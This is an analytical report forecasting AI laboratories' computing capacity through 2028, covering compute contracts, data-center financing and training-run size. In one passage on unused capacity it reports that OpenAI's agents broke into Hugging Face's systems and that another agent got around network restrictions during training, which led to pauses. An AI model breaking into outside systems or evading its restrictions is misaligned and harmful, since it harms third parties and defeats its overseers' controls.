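Google, the clearest example, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or roughly 4 million H100e after allowing for chips not yet installed. About half of this went to Google's cloud business, which serves outside customers (including Anthropic) and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Google DeepMind shared the other half with the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at 1.58 million H100e, about 40% of the total, so counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's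 would overstate DeepMind's capacity by a factor of 2.5.

A site can also change users quickly. Colossus 1 in Memphis has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 MW of capacity, according to Augment Pulse. xAI built it for its own models, but in May 2026 SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. A projection has to add this capacity to Anthropic's fleet and subtract it from SpaceXAI's.

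The two companies have since expanded the deal to as much as $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which would rent 2.9 GW at OpenAI's price. But Colossus 1 and 2 together had only about 1.5 GW in late November 2026. Even if Anthropic rented all of both sites, it would be paying about $24 billion per gigawatt each year, nearly twice the usual price. The dollar value of a contract signed at short notice is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity it covers.

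Anthropic's other suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own needs first. Forlini describes a new program, Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases data centers and equipment through outside partners instead of renting from a cloud company. As the program grows, less of Anthropic's capacity will appear in the big cloud companies' order books.

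### OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts

OpenAI has deals with chip makers and cloud companies. Sowa, in *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, lists the early chip deals, and HackerNoon's *OpenAI Partners With Broadcom to Build 10GW of Custom AI Chips* gives Broadcom's schedule. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), a German stock market report from December, gives the amounts of the cloud deals, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* gives the Amazon figure in gigawatts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* has newer information on Nvidia and AMD.

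| OpenAI's partner | Size | Dates | Conditions and status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | About 12 GW | By 2030 | Includes planned as well as existing commitments |
| AMD (chips) | 6 GW | From 2026, over several years | First racks running for customers that include OpenAI |
| Broadcom (chips OpenAI designs) | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | Joint development, with some outside financing planned |
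| Oracle (cloud) | Up to 4.5 GW, about $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Some sites late |
| Microsoft (cloud) | $250 billion | Not stated | No gigawatts given |
| Amazon (cloud) | 2 GW, $138 billion | Not stated | A $38 billion contract, later increased by $100 billion |

Many of the cloud amounts are maximums rather than guaranteed payments. The AMD deal is unusual in that it grants OpenAI rights to acquire AMD shares, tied to performance milestones, according to MEXC's *Gelembung $300B OpenAI*. This gives OpenAI a reason to install AMD's chips even if it would otherwise prefer Nvidia's.

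Anthropic's contracts are better documented because the company filed its prospectus in October 2026. The next table uses the contract terms in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Amazon's capacity in gigawatts comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

| Anthropic's partner | Size | Dates | Conditions and status in late 2026 |
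|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPUs) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some capacity in 2026 and more from 2027 | Anthropic can't cancel unless there is a default |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Minimum payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on the capacity provided |
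| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Minimum payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel parts that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029, with full capacity expected in December 2026 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

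Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia capacity from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, and expects to buy more than $20 billion of AMD equipment. Most of these deals are hard to leave, so they are good evidence of the capacity Anthropic will have in 2028. The exception is the SpaceX deal, which either company will have had several chances to end by 1 January 2028. SpaceX might also want the chips back for its own models, so it seems reasonable to count only half of that capacity in a central estimate for 2028.

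Public figures for the size of the TPU deals, in gigawatts, vary widely. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts" starting in 2027. inter.capital gives 3.5 GW from 2027 through 2031, while Futurum Group gives 5 GW. 22V Research reports that Broadcom expects Anthropic's demand to be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. It is unclear whether the 10 GW includes the 5 GW.

The lease payments help to choose between them. Lenders have financed a little over 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic with $34.5 billion of debt. At that price, Broadcom's $161 billion of leases would cover nearly 5 GW, which fits its forecast for 2027. The additional $125–150 billion would cover only about 4 GW, delivered over four years. So most of the 2027 demand seems to be under contract, but much of the 2028 demand may not be.

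### One gigawatt, several announcements

OpenAI's three chip deals add up to 28 GW. In April 2026, OpenAI also announced that it had contracted 10 GW of capacity in the United States. Adding the two figures to get 38 GW would probably count some capacity twice, because most of the 10 GW consists of buildings and cloud services that need chips, and the chip makers expect to supply those chips.

The cloud contracts support this reading. At $13 billion per gigawatt a year, Microsoft's $250 billion contract would provide 2.4 to 3.8 GW if it lasts five to eight years. Adding Oracle's 4.5 GW and Amazon's 2 GW gives 9 to 10 GW, close to OpenAI's own total.

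The chip makers may also be competing for the same buildings. 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that suppliers were double counting his company's demand. He explained that when the industry had essentially one supplier, that supplier could ask companies like OpenAI what they expected to need. Now, he said, each supplier assumes that OpenAI will buy all of its chips. Altman benefits if suppliers compete harder for his orders, but he had little reason to make OpenAI's growth sound smaller.

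A new announcement can repeat capacity that was already announced, as with OpenAI's deal with the cloud company TensorWave. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that OpenAI will rent 457 MW of AMD chips for six years, starting in the first half of 2027 and reaching full size by early 2028. These chips are part of OpenAI's partnership with AMD, so they shouldn't be added to that partnership's 6 GW. TensorWave had also planned to lease up to 650 MW at a Texas campus from the developer Fermi, but that agreement lapsed, and Fermi then signed an unnamed cloud company for 600 MW there. Adding all three deals together gives about 1.7 GW, but only 457 MW of that is known to be for OpenAI.

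Anthropic's TPU project involves even more companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces five data centers with a total of 1,428 MW of IT power. One of them, Lake Mariner in New York State, has 378 MW.

| Company | Role at Lake Mariner | What to do with its announcement |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | Builds and owns the data center | Count 378 MW when the buildings have power |
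| Fluidstack | Rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to Anthropic | Use it to identify the tenant |
| Google | Guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent | Add nothing |
| Broadcom | Supplies TPU systems and supports their financing | Use it to identify the chips |
| Anthropic | Uses the computing capacity | Assign the 378 MW to its fleet |

If all five companies reported their part in gigawatts, an analyst could count 378 MW as 1.9 GW.

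### How to count capacity once

The safest method is to count powered sites first, and only then decide which chips they contain and who uses them:

1. Start from the laboratory's last known fleet.
2. List the buildings that should gain power after that date, with their IT power and a delay allowance.
3. Choose the chips for each building from chip makers' deals and the opening date. Add no power for the chips.
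4. Assign each building to its users. If a laboratory rents half of a building, count half.
5. Subtract the capacity already counted from each contract. Keep whatever is left in a separate list of contracts without sites.
6. Remove rentals that have ended, and any capacity the laboratory has passed on to someone else.

The first step matters because most of a fleet isn't at famous sites, so starting from zero and adding known campuses would miss much of a laboratory's capacity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's two running buildings at Abilene had 206 MW of IT power, only 11% of the company's 1.9 GW. New Carlisle, with about 0.47 million H100e, made up about 40% of Anthropic's fleet.

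A forecast should count only part of the capacity in the separate list, because companies drop projects. OpenAI reached its 10 GW while pulling back from an expansion in Texas, pausing a site in Britain and abandoning one in Norway. The forecast should count an even smaller share of the capacity in requests for grid connections. In Britain these requests rose from 41 GW to 125 GW in less than a year, and TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* points out that a project can be in the queue for a connection without a customer or finished financing.

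Thinking Machines Lab, a much smaller AI developer, is an extreme case. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia to deploy at least 1 GW of Vera Rubin systems, planned for early 2027, without disclosing a site. Large campuses have taken 16 to 29 months from land clearing to their first gigawatt, so one started after the announcement would be very unlikely to reach 1 GW before the second half of 2027. The company could deploy the systems sooner by renting space in existing buildings, but a list of sites would already include those buildings.

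The early 2027 date probably refers to the first systems, since the partnership runs for several years. The forecasting company FutureSearch uses the announcement as its main evidence for Thinking Machines' future capacity, but lowered its estimate somewhat because the laboratory might not be able to finance so much equipment. The gigawatt should add nothing to a projection of total capacity until someone identifies a site. It is better to treat it as a maximum in a projection for Thinking Machines alone.

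### Can the laboratory pay for it?

Epoch AI puts the cost of building and equipping a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which fits the Blackwell generation. Construction debt for the five sites in Anthropic's project was $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and adding the $25 billion that Nvidia could earn on a gigawatt of Blackwell systems brings the total to about $36 billion. For Rubin systems, Nvidia could earn $40 billion per gigawatt, which brings the total to about $51 billion. This is close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given as a possible cost, according to The Information. A projection for 2028 should therefore use about $50 billion per gigawatt for most new Nvidia capacity. Computing power still becomes cheaper, because a gigawatt of Rubin provides more than twice as many H100e as a gigawatt of Blackwell.

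OpenAI's 28 GW of chip deals would cost between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion at these prices. The owners of the data centers pay first and charge rent, so OpenAI needs enough revenue and funding to cover the rent but doesn't have to raise the full sum itself.

This has become doubtful for OpenAI. In October, Wheatley's *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026) covered the first bad news. In December, Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target, and that growth had stalled since September. OpenAI had also cut its planned funding round from at least $30 billion to $20 billion.

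The Oracle contract alone would cost about $60 billion a year at full size, more than all of OpenAI's current revenue. If OpenAI reached 12 GW by the end of 2027, as its internal forecast might mean, the rent would be around $156 billion a year. Revenue would have to triple in 13 months to match that rent. OpenAI says its enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter, so a recovery is possible. But the capacity it has contracted for now looks more like an upper bound on its 2028 fleet than a central estimate.

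Anthropic is in a better position because it could pay what it owes over the next year even if its revenue stopped growing. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year, and that it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June.

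The payments get harder to meet after the first year. Of the $900.9 billion in total commitments, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, and the part of that due after the first year averages $117 billion a year, 1.7 times Anthropic's current revenue. Kahn (2026) emphasizes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic mostly can't get out of its own commitments. About 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Chief executive Dario Amodei has argued that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, which should leave some room for slower growth than expected.

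The data centers also need lenders. Anthropic announced its project when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI's August 2026 study examined how lenders came to finance it. A separate company borrows the $34.5 billion, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of this protected debt and demanded 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. They release the money as equipment arrives and are due to have released about $24 billion by summer 2027, so roughly 70% of the systems should be in place by then.

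Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of the leading laboratories. Its study is good evidence that lenders would finance one gigawatt, but weaker evidence that they would finance ten or twenty, because the loans depended on support from Broadcom and Google. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW for several laboratories through 2028. Broadcom's maximum exposure on the first deal is $29 billion, and repeating those terms for 20 GW would expose it to roughly $400 billion to $600 billion. Lenders might stop requiring such support if the early leases go well, but the study also predates the news about OpenAI's revenue.

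OpenAI has already run into this limit. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that OpenAI tried to build its own sites in 2025 and found that lenders offered much better terms when Oracle signed the lease. Oracle now has about $167 billion of debt, including leases, and a credit rating one step above junk. OpenAI's computing power in 2028 depends partly on whether Oracle can keep borrowing.

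### How long a laboratory can outgrow the world's supply

A laboratory can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only by taking a larger share of it:

future share = present share × (laboratory's annual growth ÷ world's annual growth)^years

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million of the 12–16 million H100e then running, or 11–15%. The next table extends this to the end of 2028 at different growth rates. The last column shows the IT power OpenAI would need if its whole fleet were Rubin chips. Older chips would need more power for the same computing capacity.

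| OpenAI's annual growth | World's annual growth | OpenAI's fleet (million H100e) | Share of world capacity | Minimum IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 112 | 26–34% | 40 GW |
| 4× | 2.5× | 112 | 45–59% | 40 GW |
| 3× | 2.5× | 47 | 19–25% | 17 GW |
| 2.5× | 2.5× | 27 | 11–15% | 10 GW |

Fourfold growth through 2028 isn't credible. It would require 40 GW, more than three times what OpenAI forecasts it might have at the end of 2027. If the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would also have to take 56–74% of the computing power added in 2028, leaving 26–44% for Google, Meta, Anthropic and everyone else.

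The limit arrives sooner if two laboratories grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity grew fourfold each year and the world's grew threefold, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years. If the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold each year instead, their share would reach 40% in a year and a half, by the middle of 2027, and 82% at the end of 2028.

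Other users won't give up capacity easily. Many have long-term contracts, and Google and Meta own their chips and need them for their own products. A laboratory can sometimes take over someone else's capacity, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but SpaceX's price suggests this is expensive.

Once a laboratory can't increase its share of total production, its computing power can grow only as fast as production does. Epoch AI estimates that fourfold growth a year would then require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Investment by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends would increase new computing power about 2.2-fold a year. For a laboratory that already has a large share, 2–3× a year is a more realistic assumption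 for 2028 than the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025.

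## From a laboratory's chips to one training run

A laboratory doesn't put all its chips into one training run. Some serve users, many run experiments, and others are at the wrong site or of the wrong type. The largest run the laboratory could carry out depends on how many chips it would commit, how long it would use them, and how efficiently they would work.

### The training formula

training compute = H100e in the run × 1.979e15 × utilization × seconds

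Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run uses. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on 1 million H100e, about as many as OpenAI's Abilene site holds, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilization. The run performs 1e6 × 1.979e15 × 0.3 × 8.64e6 = 5.1e27 FLOP, ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Training compute (FLOP) |
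|---|---|
| None | 5.1e27 |
| 250,000 H100e | 1.3e27 |
| 4 million H100e | 2.1e28 |
| 15% utilization | 2.6e27 |
| 40% utilization | 6.8e27 |
| 60 days | 3.1e27 |
| 150 days | 7.7e27 |

Combining the three low values gives 3.8e26 FLOP, and combining the three high ones gives 4.1e28, about a hundred times as much. Most of that range comes from the number of chips, which varies by a factor of 16. Utilization and run length each vary by less than a factor of three.

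Since H100e measures 8-bit speed, the utilization in the formula must also be a share of the 8-bit peak. Many published rates are shares of the 16-bit peak instead. A run that reaches 30% of an H100's 16-bit peak reaches 15% of its 8-bit peak. On a Rubin chip, 30% of the 16-bit peak would be about 7% of the 8-bit peak.

### How laboratories divide their chips

The most detailed public breakdown for a large laboratory is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. It starts from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors that September, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research. The accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion, and combined research with training because it isn't known how OpenAI distinguishes them. On these assumptions,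 research and development (R&D) took $5 billion of $6.8 billion, or 74%.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars using standard assumptions about utilization and price. The estimates for all the final runs total about $500 million, or roughly 10% of R&D spending and 7% of all compute spending. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate is rough, but even if the final runs cost twice as much, about 80% of the R&D spending would have gone elsewhere.

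In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied the same method to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases a model. The table shows their results alongside newer figures on how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute.

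| Company and period | R&D as a share of compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | – |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | – |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | – | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is high mainly because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the research behind those models from the total. Despite large differences in size, all three companies used most of their R&D compute for something other than final runs.

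Epoch AI bases the even split for OpenAI in 2025 on reported figures. Inference's share rose, but R&D spending grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, so OpenAI also had more compute for training. Tom's Hardware used Anthropic's prospectus, and some estimates of its own, to calculate that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude. The prospectus doesn't separate final training runs from other research. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so inference's low share may partly reflect a shortage.

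Some estimates give training a much larger share. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI put the industry's split at roughly one third each for training, experiments and inference. That is hard to reconcile with 7% for final runs unless "training" includes much more than the runs behind released models. OpenAI's own training category was $3 billion, six times what Epoch AI attributes to final runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects 20% for training runs, 20% for synthetic data and 35% for experiments.

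A yearly share also understates how much of a fleet one run occupies while it lasts:

share of the fleet during the run = share of the year's chip time × 365 ÷ days in the run

Spending is a fair proxy for chip time. If one 100-day run had used OpenAI's entire 7% for 2024, it would have occupied about 26% of the company's fleet at its average size that year. The estimate from GPT-4.5's cluster is similar. OpenAI's fleet would have passed 200,000 H100e around the middle of 2024, so a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s was 20–50% of it.

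### Why a fleet is not one machine

The chips in a large training run combine their results after every step, so they all have to wait for the slowest one, and mixing old and new chips wastes much of the newer ones' speed. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 contains three generations of Nvidia hardware, which makes it inefficient for training, according to a Tom's Hardware article. The article, citing a report by Mirae Asset, says that xAI moved its main training work to Colossus 2, which has only Blackwell chips. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1 and, according to the same article, uses it for inference.

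Anthropic's fleet is even more mixed. The company trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and assigns each kind of work to the chips that suit it best. This is efficient for many jobs, but a single pretraining run would probably use only one type of chip. An estimate for Anthropic should therefore start from its largest group of similar chips instead of its total H100e. OpenAI's fleet has been more uniform, but its contracts for AMD's chips and its own Broadcom chips will make it less so by 2028.

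Even a uniform site may not be fully available for one training run. SpaceX said in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting capacity there to Anthropic. A laboratory with paying customers also has to keep enough chips to serve them during the busiest hours. Some of those chips can do other work at night, but a training run that needs all its chips at once can't easily use chips that are available only part of the time.

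### Training across several sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that a laboratory could use data parallelism to spread one pretraining run over sites thousands of kilometers apart. At each training step, a model processes a batch of text and computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust its parameters. With data parallelism, every site keeps a copy of the model and processes a share of the batch proportional to its speed. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients so that all the copies receive the same adjustment. Google used this strategy to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar one on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart.

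Epoch AI's example is a 10 GW run in the eastern United States:

1. It places data centers next to 23 gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each, and connects them with 4,800 km of dedicated optical fiber.
2. The sites hold about 3.7 million GB200 chips with a combined speed of 2e22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilization they perform about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's total.
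3. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
4. To lengthen the run by at most 5%, the sites must exchange their gradients in about a quarter of a second. The signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, the whole exchange takes 220 milliseconds.
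5. The network costs about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the server racks.

The batch size is the weakest part of the example. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI extrapolated the figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments, while DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used at most 63 million. With 63-million-token batches, each step would take only 0.27 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange after each one could stretch the run from 100 days to about 180. Faster links would help, but the exchange can't take less than the signal's travel time, which would still add about 9% to the run. Placing the sites closer together would shorten that travel time.

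Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build larger single sites before they rely on distant ones. Long links can fail, and the software is more complicated when it has to save progress and schedule work across many sites. A developer with distant sites also has to get permits in several states. A single site can run any training method, including future ones that require more communication. Companies would spread out mainly to get power, because utilities can connect several medium-sized sites more easily than one enormous one. Microsoft is already planning a network that would let it train across regions.

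The largest runs in 2028 will also probably be small enough for single sites. The white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute forecasts that the largest runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030, with their power demand growing 2.2 to 2.9-fold a year. At those growth rates, they would draw roughly 0.8–1.9 GW in 2028. Several campuses due by then could supply that much, although most of them serve more than one purpose. A projection for 2028 should therefore treat the largest uniform site a laboratory can use as the normal limit for a pretraining run, and a multi-site run as the upper case.

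### Utilization and run length

Most public figures for utilization are assumptions. Epoch AI uses 30% in its 10 GW example, and AI 2027 uses 40%. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for pretraining, mostly measured against the 16-bit peak. They chose a lower range than Epoch AI's usual one because the Chinese companies' H800 chips have slower memory and connections than the H100. For a 2028 run in 8-bit arithmetic, 30% is a plausible central value, but no one outside the laboratories can check it against a recent large run.

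Equipment failures reduce a run's useful time. When a chip fails in a large synchronized run, the others may have to wait while the operator replaces it and reloads the last saved state. ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google Cloud cut recovery on TPUs from hours to two to five minutes. With one stoppage a day, a two-hour recovery would take up 8% of a run's time, and a five-minute recovery about 0.3%. The claim describes a product that Google sells and gives no failure rate. If a utilization figure already includes stopped time, subtracting that time from the number of days would count it twice.

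Training runs have lengthened by 26–50% a year, according to Epoch AI, and many now last more than 100 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects run length to grow by only 10–20% a year through 2030, because a laboratory can't use the better chips and methods that appear during a long run until the run ends.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a laboratory fixes its chips and methods when a run starts, and the value of what it could start with grows *g*-fold a year. A run of *d* years that must end on a given date then produces a result proportional to *d* × *g*^(−*d*), which is greatest when

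*d* = 1 ÷ ln(*g*)

If only the available compute grows, at 2.5× a year, the best length for a training run is about 400 days. If better methods also triple the value of each operation every year, *g* is 7.5 and the best length falls to about 180 days. Competition and the risk of a failed run push the practical length lower. If runs lengthen by 10–20% a year from 100 days in 2026, they will last 121–144 days in 2028.

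A run's compute also depends on its start date. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December 2028 begins on 22 September. If the fleet grows 2.5-fold that year, it will be 22% smaller in September than at the end of December. Using the year-end fleet to estimate the compute of a run that ends in 2028 would therefore give too high a figure, unless the laboratory adds chips during the run.

### How reinforcement learning changes the calculation

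In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Laboratories then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Most of the work in RL is generating those attempts. This is inference, which usually uses less of a chip's arithmetic speed. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for RL in the main text of their study but give 1–10% in the technical appendix. For a given amount of RL, the appendix figures would double the chip time at the high end of the utilization range and quintuple it at the low end.

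Suppose the 1 million H100e in the earlier example spend 50 of their 100 days on RL at 5% utilization and the other 50 on pretraining at 30%. Training compute falls from 5.1e27 to 3.0e27 FLOP, and RL contributes only a seventh of that total. Assuming 30% utilization for all 100 days would therefore overstate training compute by 70%.

RL can also lengthen training, because it needs a pretrained model to start from and takes time to design and test. But chips at different sites can generate attempts without exchanging results at every step, so RL can use parts of a fleet that would be of little use for pretraining, such as older chips or distant sites. As RL grows, the size of the largest site limits a run's total compute less, though it still limits pretraining.

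### Available compute that a laboratory doesn't use

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, but GPT-4.5's estimated cluster and run length imply roughly 1e26 to 4e26 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

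Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new reinforcement learning methods. Until late 2024, laboratories typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. The new methods made additional compute after pretraining so useful that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match one given $200 million and $2 million under the old approach.

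This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than OpenAI had while Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI's R&D spending was rising throughout, so a shortage of chips for the final run was probably not the main cause. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because later training could not keep growing faster than everything else for long.

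Safety and security problems can also leave capacity unused. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI later paused RL training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned RL run on a longer hold, until 28 August. In September, another agent got around network restrictions during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training in which its most capable models used tools.

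Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to better protect the model from theft. Such a delay doesn't necessarily make a run smaller, and the chips can do other work in the meantime. But a month's delay would move a run due to end in December 2028 into 2029, so a projection should allow for delays even if the chips arrive on time.

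### Training compute of 2026 models

The best-documented training run of 2026 is GPT-6 Astra's, which OpenAI released in September. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (第一财经, 2026) reports that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's research vice president, said the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. The article describes the run as OpenAI's largest training project so far, which supports Epoch AI's prediction. If the GPUs were GB200s, 100,000 of them would equal about 253,000 H100e, or roughly two of Abilene's eight buildings.

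The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days, without naming a source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion is not independent evidence for that length, because it is the same number of days multiplied by the number of GPUs and an assumed hourly price. For a run of 90 to 120 days, the formula gives 1.2e27 to 1.6e27 FLOP at 30% utilization. If utilization could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, the range widens to 0.6e27 to 2.1e27 FLOP.

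Astra's pretraining therefore probably used between one and four times as much compute as Grok 4. If training compute had grown 5× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026. Astra could still be close to that trend if its RL training was large. Another laboratory may also have carried out a bigger run. No similar chip count seems to be public for Anthropic's Fable models.

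The number of chips is a better guide to how OpenAI uses its fleet. At 253,000 H100e, the run would have occupied about 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and perhaps 7–9% of its mid-2026 fleet, both well below the 20–50% for GPT-4.5. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that OpenAI's next training run would use 400,000 GPUs, which could fill the Texas site. He gave no date or duration. If those GPUs were GB200s, they would equal about 1 million H100e, or 15–20% of the 5.0–6.7 million that outside forecasts imply for OpenAI at the end of 2026.

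For 2028, a reasonable range for one pretraining run is 10–25% of the fleet, as long as a single site can hold that many similar chips. OpenAI committed a larger share to GPT-4.5, but in 2024 it had far fewer users to serve and a fleet small enough for one cluster to make up a large part of it.

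## How earlier projections compare with what was built

Three analysts published projections of this kind between mid-2024 and spring 2025, and companies have since built enough to check part of each. It is better to score world computing power, the laboratory's fleet, the largest site, the date and the training run separately than to check only the totals, because a forecaster can be right about the world's chips and wrong about what one laboratory does with them, or can make two mistakes that offset each other.

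The figures for what was built are also estimates. The estimate of 1.2e27 to 1.6e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining assumes 30% utilization for 90 to 120 days.

### Nesov's three steps to 2028

In December 2024, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, projected the largest training systems in three steps.

| Step | Chips | Power | Cost | Training compute (16-bit FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
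| Running in 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 150 MW | $5 billion | 4e26 |
| Built in 2025, for models of 2026 | About 500,000 B200s | 1 GW | $30–50 billion | 5e27 |
| Ready by 2028, perhaps late 2027 | Not stated | 5 GW | $100–200 billion | 5e28 |

The 4e26 figure is based on the H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak for four months. Using five times as many chips, each 2.5 times as fast, gives 5e27. The last step was conditional because Nesov thought $100–200 billion was too much to spend on one system without a stronger case, which he expected o3's successors to provide.

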